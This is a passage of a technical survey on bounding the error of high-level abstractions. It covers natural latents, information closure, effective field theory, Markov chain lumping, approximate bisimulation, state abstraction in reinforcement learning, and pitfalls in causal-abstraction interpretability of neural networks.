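For a gas in equilibrium, let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two distant regions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent because we can estimate it from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and once we know it, learning one state gives almost no further information about the other.

The approximate conditions use two standard quantities. The conditional entropy H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B. The conditional mutual information I(A; B | C) is how much B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. A latent is approximately natural if

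- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε_med
- H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent Λ_B satisfies mediation and Alice's latent Λ_A satisfies redundancy, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so Bob's latent nearly determines Alice's. The proof follows the information. Once we know Λ_B, the remaining uncertainty about Λ_A has two parts: what X₁ would remove and what would still remain. The part that remains is at most ε_red, because X₁ nearly determines Λ_A. For the other part, note that Λ_A is also nearly a function of X₂. Anything X₁ reveals about it must therefore be information that X₁ and X₂ still share given Λ_B, which is at most ε_med, or uncertainty that X₂ leaves, which is at most ε_red.

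Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants this guarantee for every latent that Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Then X₁ must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

In one example, a coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (heads or tails), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, mostly when the coin is nearly fair. The theorem therefore limits the uncertainty about the first batch's median, given the bias, to about 0.12 bits. The proof also allows the two redundancy errors to be counted separately, which lowers the limit to 0.058 bits.

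Such a bound also limits the error rate. By a standard inequality, the probability that the best guess is wrong is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. Someone who knows the bias can therefore guess the median with an error rate of at most 2.9%. For a rare event, such a bound may be uninformative. The detector's output has only 0.00002 bits of entropy in total, so even an unrelated latent "determines" it to within 0.00002 bits.

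The theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post, shows what can happen when their predictions differ. Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But the message is approximately a natural latent for Alice, and an empty latent is approximately natural for Bob, so their latents differ by a million bits. Their predictions are almost as far apart as possible in total variation, so the example is mainly a warning against treating a KL divergence of 50 bits as small.

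### How small the two errors can be

Exact natural latents hardly ever exist. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of one fair bit. That bit is an exact natural latent. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) points out that if X₂ is replaced with an independent random bit 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a constant can be computed with certainty both from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

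A weaker form of redundancy allows the latent to contain some randomness of its own. It requires only that X₂ adds almost nothing about Λ for someone who knows X₁, and vice versa. Even these errors have a minimum size. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) derives an identity that holds for every latent and every distribution:

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

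The left side is the total redundancy error. The right side is the information that Λ carries about the two observations together, minus the information the observations share, plus the mediation error. A latent that explains the whole correlation usually has to carry more information than the observations share, and the excess is redundancy error.

The post then solves the case of two measurements with a joint normal distribution. If mediation is exact and the correlation is ρ, at least one of the redundancy errors is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) or more, which approaches half a bit as the measurements become almost identical. For example, if Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of a biased die, adding Bob's run doubles Alice's data and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias. That gives her half a bit of information, however much data she already had. Allowing some mediation error lowers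 the bound, but near a correlation of 1 the larger of the errors is still at least about 0.21 bits.

A latent variable with its own randomness is awkward to translate, and Wentworth and Lorell ask whether a deterministic one can always replace it without much more error. Resampling is one step towards an answer. It replaces Λ with a fresh draw from its distribution given X₁. The new latent depends on X₁ alone, so X₂ adds no information about it once X₁ is known. We also need X₁ to add little beyond what X₂ already tells us about the new latent.

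*Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, a 2025 post, presented a flawed proof that the new error is at most about nine times the original errors in KL divergence. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which almost all the probability falls on one outcome, and later one in which the ratio of the new error to the original errors grows without limit. The proof assumed that a quadratic approximation to KL divergence would hold once all the errors were shrunk enough. That approximation requires the ratio between two probabilities to be close to 1, but shrinking both together leaves their ratio unchanged.

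The claim is true for Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the proof adds three distances, each the square root of a divergence. Let ε₁ be the original error for someone who knows X₁, and ε₂ the error for someone who knows X₂. The joint distribution with the new latent is √ε₁ away from the original, which is √ε₂ away from a version in which the latent depends only on X₂. That version is at most √ε₁ from one that satisfies the missing condition, because averaging never increases the distance. The total distance is at most 2√ε₁ + √ε₂. If both errors equal ε, this is 3√ε, so the divergence is at most 9ε.

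A weaker result still holds for KL divergence. Redrawing the latent from X₁ and then from X₂ moves the distribution at most ε₁ + ε₂ from the original. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem is unaffected, because its proof doesn't use resampling. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* settles the Gaussian case of the question about deterministic latents, but reports that the general question was open as of July 2026.

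### Information closure

A natural latent summarises what two observations share. For a system that changes over time, a useful summary should also predict its own future. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas et al., 2024) builds a theory of high-level processes on this idea. It compares them to software, whose behaviour a programmer can predict without tracking the electrons in the hardware.

The condition is called information closure. Let Z be the high-level state and X the low-level state. The high level is informationally closed if

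I(Z_future; X_past | Z_past) = 0

so someone who knows the high-level past gains nothing by learning the low-level past. For a Markov chain, this is closely related to lumping, which merges states without spoiling predictions. *Emergence* (2025), a review, explains two related conditions. Causal closure means that people can control the system at the high level without knowing the low-level details, and Rosas and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to information closure under their definitions. Computational closure is less restrictive. It concerns the ε-machine, a model that groups together all pasts that lead to the same forecast.

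If closure is only approximate, the left-hand side measures how much information leaks from the low level. It equals the average KL divergence between the forecast from the full low-level past and the forecast from the high-level past alone. By Pinsker's inequality, two forecasts can differ by t in total variation only if their divergence is at least 2t². Markov's inequality then gives

Pr(the forecasts differ by at least t) ≤ leak / (2t²)

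with the leak in nats. A small leak therefore supports the claim that low-level details would rarely change a forecast by much.

Suppose the detector receives a new random input every second, and its output appears one second after T changes. Past outputs give no information about the next one, but T determines it. The leak is still only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, because T is almost always 0. The formula implies that knowing T changes the forecast by one half or more in at most 0.003% of seconds. When T is 1, an observer of T knows that an unsafe output is coming, while someone who sees only past outputs still gives it a chance of one in a million. A leak measured in normal operation also does not show what happens when an experimenter forces T to 1.

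## Coarse-graining in physics, Markov chains and control theory

The measures so far mostly compare the end states of two complete runs. A system that keeps running can have far too many runs to compare, so researchers in several fields measure the error of a single step and then prove a limit on how large it can become over time. Each proof needs an extra condition, which in physics is usually a wide gap between the scales the model keeps and those it leaves out, and for Markov chains and control systems is usually that the effects of past errors fade.

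### Errors whose size is known in advance

An effective field theory describes particles and forces at low energies and leaves out whatever happens above a much higher energy, called the cutoff. Burgess (2007) explains in *Introduction to Effective Field Theory* that such theories rely on the large gap between these two energies. Their errors depend mainly on the ratio of the experiment's energy to the cutoff, so physicists can estimate an error without knowing the details of what the theory leaves out.

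School physics contains a simple analogue. Raising a mass m to a height h takes an energy of mgh if gravity is equally strong at every height. Gravity actually weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, and the exact answer is

mgh · (1 − x + x² − x³ + …), with x = h/R

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. For an airliner at 10 km, x is about 0.0016, so mgh is wrong by about 0.16%. Nobody has to calculate the later terms to know that they are tiny. For a satellite at 36,000 km, x is more than 5, each term is larger than the one before, and the simple formula is useless.

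An effective field theory expands a prediction X in the same way:

X = X₀ · (c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …)

Here x is the energy divided by the cutoff, and X₀ sets the overall scale. If a physicist keeps the terms up to x^k, and no omitted coefficient is larger than c, the error is at most X₀ · c · x^(k+1)/(1 − x). With x = 0.1, c = 1 and the first three terms, this bound is about 0.11% of X₀.

Physicists need rules, called power counting, to decide which terms belong to which order. *The Art of Counting* (2025) gives an example from an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. Using an interaction from the leading group of corrections once contributes at the second power of 1/cutoff. Using two such interactions contributes at the fourth power, as does using one interaction from the next group. At a tenth of the cutoff energy, second-power contributions are roughly 1% and fourth-power contributions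 are roughly 0.01%. A physicist who includes only some of the fourth-power contributions has no reason to expect an error below 0.01%.

The estimate assumes naturalness, meaning that the coefficients are all of roughly similar size. *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) warns that the truncation error could far exceed the usual estimate if the next term were anomalously large. In the example above, if c₃ were 50 instead of about 1, the error would be about 5% instead of 0.11%.

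*Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory* (2015) expresses its assumption about the unknown coefficients as a probability distribution. The coefficients that physicists have already calculated show what size is typical. If the first three are 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5, a fourth coefficient of 50 would be very surprising. Averaging over the unknown coefficients gives a probability distribution for the error. This result depends on the distribution assumed for the coefficients, so it does not give a worst-case bound.

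### Averaging over fast variables

In molecular simulation, the low-level state may contain the position of every atom in a protein and the water around it, while a chemist cares only about one angle that shows which shape the protein is in. The force on that angle depends on all the other atoms, so no equation in the angle alone describes its motion exactly.

Legoll and Lelièvre (2009), in *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations*, replace the force at each value of the angle with its mean over all the positions that the other atoms would occupy at equilibrium. This works well if the angle changes slowly and the other atoms move quickly, because those atoms then run through their usual positions before the angle changes much.

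Their theorem bounds the resulting error for molecules that slide towards lower energy while random collisions push them around. When the high-level variable is an ordinary position, the bound is

KL(real distribution at time t ‖ model's distribution at time t) ≤ (βκ/2ρ)² · (D₀ − D_t)

The left side is the KL divergence from the previous section, applied to the high-level variable. D_t is the KL divergence of the whole low-level system from equilibrium at time t, and β is proportional to the inverse of the temperature. The constant κ limits how strongly the hidden variables affect the force on the high-level one, and ρ is large if the hidden variables settle quickly. (For a curved coordinate such as an angle, the bound has further constants.)

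The proof relies on the fact that the averaged force is wrong only to the extent that the hidden variables are out of equilibrium. While they are, the whole system moves towards equilibrium, which reduces D_t. The error therefore grows no faster than a constant multiple of the rate at which D_t falls. Because D_t cannot fall below zero, the error never exceeds (βκ/2ρ)² · D₀.

If the high-level variable is the position of a bead coupled to a hidden bead, which is held by a stiff spring, βκ/ρ is the coupling strength divided by the stiffness of that spring. If this ratio is 0.1 and D₀ is 2 nats, the divergence never exceeds 0.005 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for any event at a given time is wrong by at most 0.05.

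The bound becomes useless if the hidden variables stay in one state for too long. For example, a neighbouring group of atoms might have two stable positions and rarely switch between them. The average force would then be wrong for long periods, because the real force depends on which position the group is in. In the theorem, rare switching makes ρ very small and the bound very large.

The theorem covers the distribution at each moment, which doesn't determine how long a molecule stays in one shape (its residence time). Legoll and Lelièvre consider the distribution over whole paths more relevant in practice, because residence times depend on it. In their numerical tests on small examples, the averaged model reproduced residence times accurately when the theorem's conditions held. They also found that a model with the right equilibrium distribution can have the wrong dynamics. Models built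 from the free energy alone, which chemists often use, give each shape its correct long-run probability, but their results can differ significantly from those of the averaged model.

Later work extends the theory in both directions the 2009 paper left open. *Pathwise estimates for an effective dynamics* (2016) bounds errors along paths, and *Quantification of coarse-graining error in Langevin and overdamped Langevin dynamics* (2017) covers molecules with inertia.

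### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Lumping merges states into blocks and treats each block as one state of a smaller chain. The lumping is exact if all the states in a block have the same total probability of moving to each of the other blocks. The smaller chain then gives the correct probability of every block at every time, whatever state the system starts in.

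Suppose a machine has two normal states, A1 and A2, and a faulty state B. It moves to B with probability 0.10 from A1 and 0.12 from A2, and from B it returns to one of the normal states with probability 0.2. Merging A1 and A2 would be exact if their fault probabilities were equal. Because they differ, the merged chain needs a compromise value, and the obvious choice is their average, 0.11. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) uses the same kind of average for continuous-time chains, because this average minimises the sum of squared mismatches between the two levels.

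Let b be the real probability of being in B after t steps, b̂ the merged chain's value, and e = b − b̂ the error. The real probability of moving from the normal states to B is some average r of 0.10 and 0.12, which depends on how likely A1 and A2 are at that moment. One step changes the two values to

- real system: 0.8b + r(1 − b)
- merged chain: 0.8b̂ + 0.11(1 − b̂)

Subtracting them gives

new error = 0.69e + (r − 0.11)(1 − b)

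The last term is at most 0.01 in size, because r is within 0.01 of 0.11. Each step therefore adds at most 0.01 to the error but also shrinks the existing error to 69% of its size. If both descriptions start with the same probability of B, the error at any time is at most

0.01 · (1 + 0.69 + 0.69² + …) = 0.01/0.31 ≈ 0.032

Suppose the safety requirement is that the machine has at most a 40% chance of being faulty at any given time. If the machine starts in a normal state, the merged chain's probability of B rises towards 0.11/0.31, or about 35.5%, and never exceeds it. Adding the error bound gives 38.7%, so the real machine meets the requirement.

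In the long run, the real probability lies between 1/3 (if the machine is always in A1 when it is working) and 3/8 (if it is always in A2), so the error is at most about 0.022. The bound of 0.032 is larger because it ignores the factor 1 − b. No general formula of this kind can give a smaller bound. If the fault probabilities were 0 and 0.22 instead, with the same average, a machine that started in A1 and never moved to A2 would never fail. The merged chain would still approach 35.5%, so the error would approach 0.11/0.31, which is exactly the bound the formula gives.

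### When errors fade and when they grow

The same argument works for any system in which each step multiplies the existing error by at most c and adds at most ε:

error after t steps ≤ ε · (1 + c + c² + … + c^(t−1))

If c is less than 1, the system is contracting and the error never exceeds ε/(1 − c). If c is 1, the errors simply add up, and if c is greater than 1, they grow exponentially. With ε = 0.01, the bounds are:

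| Factor c | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 1,378 |

A navigator who estimates a ship's position only from its speed is an example of the middle row. An error of 10 metres in one hour stays in every later estimate, and the next hour adds a new error. A satellite fix would remove the accumulated error.

For Markov chains and total variation, c is the largest total variation between the next-step distributions from any two starting states, called Dobrushin's coefficient. In the merged chain, the probability of being in B after the next step is 0.11 from A and 0.8 from B, so c is 0.69. *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (2020) uses this coefficient to bound the effect of changing a chain's probabilities. The coefficient is never greater than 1, so errors in total variation never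 grow faster than linearly.

When a claim is only about blocks, it is enough to calculate c for the merged chain, which helps when the original chain has too many states to analyse. The derivation above, for example, never used the probabilities of moving between A1 and A2.

In a slow chain, a tiny one-step error can become a large long-run error. Suppose a system moves from A to B with probability 0.001 per step and back with the same probability, so it eventually spends half its time in B. A model that uses 0.002 for the first move is wrong by 0.001 per step, but it predicts that the system will spend two thirds of its time in B. Here c is 0.997, so the formula correctly gives an error bound of 0.33.

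Contraction bounds the error in the chance of being in a bad state at a given time, but many safety claims are about whether the system *ever* enters one. For the machine with fault probabilities of 0.10 and 0.12, the merged chain puts the chance of avoiding B for ten steps at 0.89¹⁰, or 31.2%. If the machine always stays in A1 until it fails, the real chance is 0.90¹⁰, or 34.9%. These differ by 0.037, which is already more than the bound of 0.032. To bound this error, we have to treat B as a state the system never leaves, which raises c from 0.69 to 0.89 and the bound to 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09.

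The difference is much larger for the detector. Suppose it receives a random input every second, and an unsafe output stays on until an operator resets it, which happens with probability 0.2 each second. In the high-level model, the output is never unsafe. At any given time, the actual chance of an unsafe output is at most 2^-20/0.2, or about one in 210,000. But the chance of at least one unsafe output in a million seconds is about 61%, because this counts unsafe outputs that have since been reset.

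### Formal bounds for reduced chains

Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, give a bound that does not require contraction:

error after k steps ≤ initial error + k · (largest one-step error)

Michel and Siegle compare distributions over the original states, so the reduced model must also specify how to divide each block's probability among its members. A refined version of their error bound weights each block's one-step error by the reduced chain's own probability of being in that block, so a badly modelled block adds little if the reduced chain rarely visits it. They also prove that the largest one-step error cannot be replaced by anything smaller in general, because some starting distribution produces exactly that error in the first step.

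Total variation is a poor measure for some systems because it ignores how far apart states are. If the real position of an object is 1.000 metres and the model gives 1.001, the total variation is 1, the largest possible value. Michel (2025), in *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains*, therefore uses the Wasserstein distance. In discrete time, the bound is

new error ≤ one-step error + (1 − κ) · old error

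where κ is now the chain's coarse Ricci curvature. To calculate it, take two states, find the Wasserstein distance between their next-step distributions, and divide by the distance between the states themselves. The curvature is 1 minus the largest such ratio. If it is positive, the chain contracts. It can also be negative, because two neighbouring states may lead to places that are far apart, and the bound then grows exponentially.

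In one of Michel's experiments, the error bound was far larger than the actual error. The model describes two clusters of workstations that break down and get repaired. Michel reduced its 820 states to 161, and the actual error at time 20 was only about 0.001. But by time 0.73 the bound had passed 12, the largest distance between two states, so it no longer constrained the error. The curvature, which took about 15 hours to calculate, was about −10, although only a negligible share of the pairs of states had values near that low.

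The bound was much tighter for a chain that moves in the same way from every point of a grid, apart from occasional returns to one fixed state. The chain's curvature was about 0.2, and the bound was at first close in size to the actual error. Michel suggests looking for bounds that can tolerate a few badly behaved pairs, since in the present method the worst pair determines how fast the error grows for the whole chain.

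The most recent of these results deals with the chance of reaching a goal before a deadline, which is needed to support a claim about whether the system ever reaches that goal. Hu, Taylor and Zhang (2026), in *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds*, merge states that the system leaves at different rates. In their example, the system leaves one state at a rate of 2 per unit of time and the other at 8, so the average waits are 1/2 and 1/8. They average the waits to get 5/16, which corresponds to a rate of 3.2. Averaging the rates would give 5 and make the merged system too fast.

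The merged chain is still inexact. It gives 5/6 as the probability of eventually reaching the goal from either state, but the true probability is 7/8 from the slower state and 3/4 from the faster one. To bound such errors, Hu and colleagues track two numbers for each block, the average error of its states and how much the individual errors differ from that average. The bound holds for every deadline and every starting state. To calculate it, an engineer needs to solve only the merged chain and compute some coefficients once from the original. Hu and colleagues proved all their results in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

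### Enlarging the unsafe set

Control engineers often want a non-probabilistic guarantee that covers every possible run. The traditional tool is bisimulation, which requires two systems to match each other's transitions and produce identical observations at each step. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) point out that identical observations are too strict a requirement for physical systems, and develop a version that allows a stated error.

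Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if we can pair up their states so that

- the outputs of paired states differ by at most ε
- whenever either system can move from a paired state, the other can make a move that leads to another pair
- every starting state of each system has a partner among the starting states of the other.

These conditions apply only to single steps, but they cover runs of any length. The two systems start in paired states, and each move leads to another pair, so their outputs stay within ε of each other at every step.

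A thermostat shows how contraction limits accumulated error. Each minute, the difference between a room's temperature and its target halves. The high-level model does the same but rounds the result to the nearest 0.1 degrees, which adds an error of at most 0.05. If the room and model temperatures are within 0.1 degrees of each other before a step, halving brings them within 0.05, and rounding leaves them within 0.1. The precision is therefore 0.1 degrees for a run of any length. If the difference shrank by only 10% a minute, the precision would be 0.05/0.1, or 0.5 degrees. If it did not shrink at all, rounding errors could keep adding up, and this argument would give no fixed precision.

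The general form of this condition is incremental stability, which means that runs that start in different states but receive the same inputs move closer together. As *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) describes, an algorithm can construct a finite model with any precision the engineer chooses if the system satisfies a version of this condition. A computer can then search the finite model for a controller and convert that controller into one for the real system.

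An engineer can transfer a safety property from the model to the real system by enlarging the unsafe set. *Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) states that the real system is safe if every state the model can reach is more than ε away from the unsafe set. This is the margin argument for worst-case error, with ε in place of α. The bisimulation conditions provide the error bound, so the engineer does not have to compare complete runs to obtain it.

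A safety claim requires matching in only one direction. The model must be able to match every move of the real system. It may also have moves that the real system lacks, because these can cause false alarms but can't hide a danger.

Enlarging the unsafe set can leave very little safe space. Suppose a drone flying down a corridor 12 metres wide must stay at least 5 metres from both walls, which leaves a safe strip 2 metres wide. If the model's precision is 0.5 metres, the strip shrinks to 1 metre, and if the precision is 1 metre, nothing is left. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) notes that the enlarged requirement can be so strict that engineers can find a provably safe controller for very few environments. For the detector, ε is 1, just as α was, so this method gives no guarantee either.

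### Near-optimal decisions from merged states

Reinforcement learning adds decisions to a Markov chain. At each step, an agent chooses an action and receives a reward, here between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise the expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The largest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ).

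Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, ask how much an agent loses by planning with merged states. In the simplest case, they merge states only if, for every action, taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards has a value within ε in all of them. The agent finds the best policy for the merged problem and uses it in the original one. Its loss, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

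2ε/(1 − γ)²

Merging introduces an error of up to ε at every step, but discounting shrinks later errors, so the total error in an action's value is at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). The agent may overestimate one action and underestimate a better one, each by this amount, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound. It can make such a mistake at every step, and adding up the discounted losses gives the other factor of 1/(1 − γ).

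The bound gets worse quickly as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200, but the largest possible total is 100. As Abel and colleagues note, a bound above the maximum total is meaningless. The bound is useful only when ε is smaller than (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 when γ is 0.99.

Grouping states by their optimal values has a practical drawback, because calculating those values means solving the original problem. Abel and colleagues therefore also consider merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε of each other. The bound is then

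2ε · (1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³

where N is the number of original states. Small differences in the probabilities of many destinations can add up, which is why N appears. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, ε has to be below about 0.000055 for the bound to mean anything.

The discount factor γ plays the same mathematical role as the contraction factor c. But errors fade in Abel and colleagues' theorem because the objective gives less weight to later rewards, whereas in the machine example they fade because the system's past has less and less effect on its current state. With γ = 0.99, a disaster at step 500 counts for less than 1% of what it would count for now. A designer could choose a lower γ and get a smaller bound without making the system any safer. Discounting therefore can't guarantee that a disaster never happens during a long run. That guarantee requires either real contraction or a limit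 on the number of steps.

### Whether neural networks meet these conditions

Each of these theorems assumes scale separation, contraction or a known form for the discarded terms. None of them shows that its assumption holds in a trained neural network, so anyone applying one to a network has to establish the assumption first.

If we treat the layers of a network as steps, contraction would require each layer to bring two slightly different internal states closer together. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it, so a difference between two states carries over to the next layer unless the new output happens to cancel it. The number of layers is fixed, so the error stays finite even without contraction, but the bound can still be very large. In Saulus and colleagues' theorem, the multiplier is over 8 million.

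A language model also writes a long text in many steps, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. A wrong word stays in the input, so its effect does not automatically fade. A designer can force a network to contract by limiting its weights, and the bound ε/(1 − c) would then apply, but these limits restrict what the network can compute.

Scale separation is hard even to define for a single pass through a network. The averaging argument needs the hidden variables to take on their usual range of values while the high-level variable barely changes. A feed-forward network computes each activation only once per input, so its unmapped components can't do this. A researcher could average over many inputs instead, but the resulting average error would depend on the distribution of inputs, which raises the problems described earlier for deployment and adversaries.

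The most useful condition for partial explanations would be a known form for the discarded terms, because it would limit the effect of the unmapped components before anyone had studied them. In an effective field theory, symmetries restrict which terms can appear, and power counting ranks them by size. The definitions of causal abstraction provide no such ranking, and they let the map τ drop any low-level variable, however strongly it might affect some inputs. For the detector, an estimate based on the typical size of T's effect would be wrong on the input that matters.

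## When a small measured error says little about the mechanism

The measures in the earlier sections take the abstraction map τ, the set of inputs and the list of mapped components as given. Someone studying a neural network has to choose all three, and if they choose badly, a wrong account of the network can have a very small error.

### When the map does the work

Networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations before looking for high-level variables in them. For each layer they choose an alignment map φ, an invertible function that turns the layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, and they assign some of these coordinates to each high-level variable. For an interchange intervention, they copy the relevant coordinates from the source run into the base run, apply the inverse of φ to recover activations,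 and let the rest of the network run as usual.

In distributed alignment search, the standard method for learning φ, the researcher chooses how many coordinates each variable gets, and training adjusts φ until the network's outputs under interchange interventions match the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, in practice rotations of the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear.

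In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the test becomes trivial if φ can be any invertible function. Any algorithm then agrees perfectly with any network under interchange interventions, provided that

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations
- for every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations produces that output
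- the network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer
- the network already gives the algorithm's answer on every ordinary input.

The proof builds φ as a lookup table. Only countably many activation patterns can arise in a layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers. So φ can give each pattern new coordinates so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole pattern. Any one coordinate is then enough to determine the value of any variable in the algorithm.

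Suppose φ maps a layer's activations to two coordinates, one for the algorithm's variable and one spare. Input A gets the coordinates (1, 1) and input B gets (2, 2). Copying the first coordinate from B into a run on A gives (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so the inverse of φ can send it to any unused activation pattern. We choose one from which the network produces the output the algorithm would give after the intervention. Doing this for every mixed pair makes the network agree perfectly with the algorithm, whatever the network computes internally.

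Because of the last condition, the theorem doesn't allow a harmless algorithm to pass as an account of a network whose ordinary outputs are harmful. The high-level model of the detector, for example, gives the wrong output on u*, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But if φ is unrestricted, a researcher learns nothing more from perfect agreement under interventions than from agreement on ordinary outputs, which they could measure without any theory of the mechanism.

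### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues trained both linear maps and non-linear ones of increasing complexity. One test used the task from the section on average error, where the answer is "true" if both pairs of objects match or neither does. They measured the accuracy of an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately. With linear maps, its accuracy fell substantially in the network's third layer, but with non-linear maps it was close to perfect in every layer. Whether the network appears to keep the two results apart in the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. Even a network with random, untrained weights reached more than 80%, on a task with only two possible answers.

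They also used the task of supplying a recipient's name, on which Asiaee tested circuits. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. They tested language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but complex maps gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy for untrained models of every size. For the largest model, the most complex map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps.

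The untrained models break the theorem's last condition, since their ordinary outputs are wrong. Their outputs under intervention were still right, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. This suggests an easy check, which is to compare how well a network does a task with and without the map's interventions. If it does better with them, some of the ability comes from the map. Sutter and colleagues found that this sometimes happened even with linear maps.

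Another check is to test the map on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences contained different names, accuracy on the test sentences was low. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so a random split of the data would not have revealed the problem. Neither would Asiaee's method, because its certificates cover only the stated distribution.

### Whether linear maps are a remedy

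Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think that a network stores the relevant information linearly. In the Pythia experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot justify formally. Researchers who have no reason to expect linear storage must weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no accepted way to do so. The same question arose earlier about probes, small classifiers trained to read a concept from a network's activations, and nobody settled it there. Using only linear maps can also hide real structure. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix.

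Linear maps can also pass the test for the wrong reason. As Sutter and colleagues recount, Makelov and colleagues showed that changing one direction in activation space can alter a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. Take a network with the input x and three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, which has no effect on the output
- h₂ = 0 on every input
- h₃ = x

The output is h₃ + 2h₂, which equals x. Now rotate the first two units by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2, and propose that p carries x to the output. With 3 as the base input and 7 as the source, copying p and converting back gives h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2. The output is then 3 + 4 = 7, exactly as the proposal predicts, and the same happens for every pair of inputs. But in ordinary runs the signal passes through h₃, and p has no influence at all. The intervention works only because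 it gives h₂ a value that no input produces. (Sutter and colleagues also report a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a method.)

*Parasite Features* (2026) gives general conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable a researcher is looking for. It also finds such imitations in experiments. With a more flexible family of maps, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding an imitation does not show that the real feature is missing, because the network may store it non-linearly. The paper therefore still recommends more flexible maps when simple ones fail, along with harder tasks.

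Some of the people who developed causal abstraction accept that the choice of map needs limits. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) compare the problem to an old one in philosophy: if a physical system runs a program whenever some mapping connects its states to the program's states, then almost anything runs almost any program. Philosophers responded with stricter conditions on the mapping, including that it preserve cause and effect. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that loose mappings still allow too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that it is most useful to approach the question through generalisation and prediction. The experiment with unfamiliar names fits this view, since the map failed when it had to predict something new.

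Researchers can also compare networks without naming an algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that agreeing with an algorithm is necessary for implementing it but not sufficient. They instead estimate whether two networks work in the same way by altering components that seem irrelevant to a task, then testing whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its altered copies than to those of the other network. On the name task, average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the GPT-2 and Pythia families but only 0.13 between them. Such a score may help show that findings about a small model also apply to a larger one, but it doesn't measure the error of any high-level model.

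### When two inputs always change together

Even a simple, fixed map can describe the wrong mechanism if the tested inputs are too similar. For example, a machine might have two buttons. The left button closes a relay, which starts a motor, while the right button only lights a lamp. The operators always press both buttons or neither. In the high-level model, a button closes a relay, which starts a motor, but τ takes the value of "button" from the right button.

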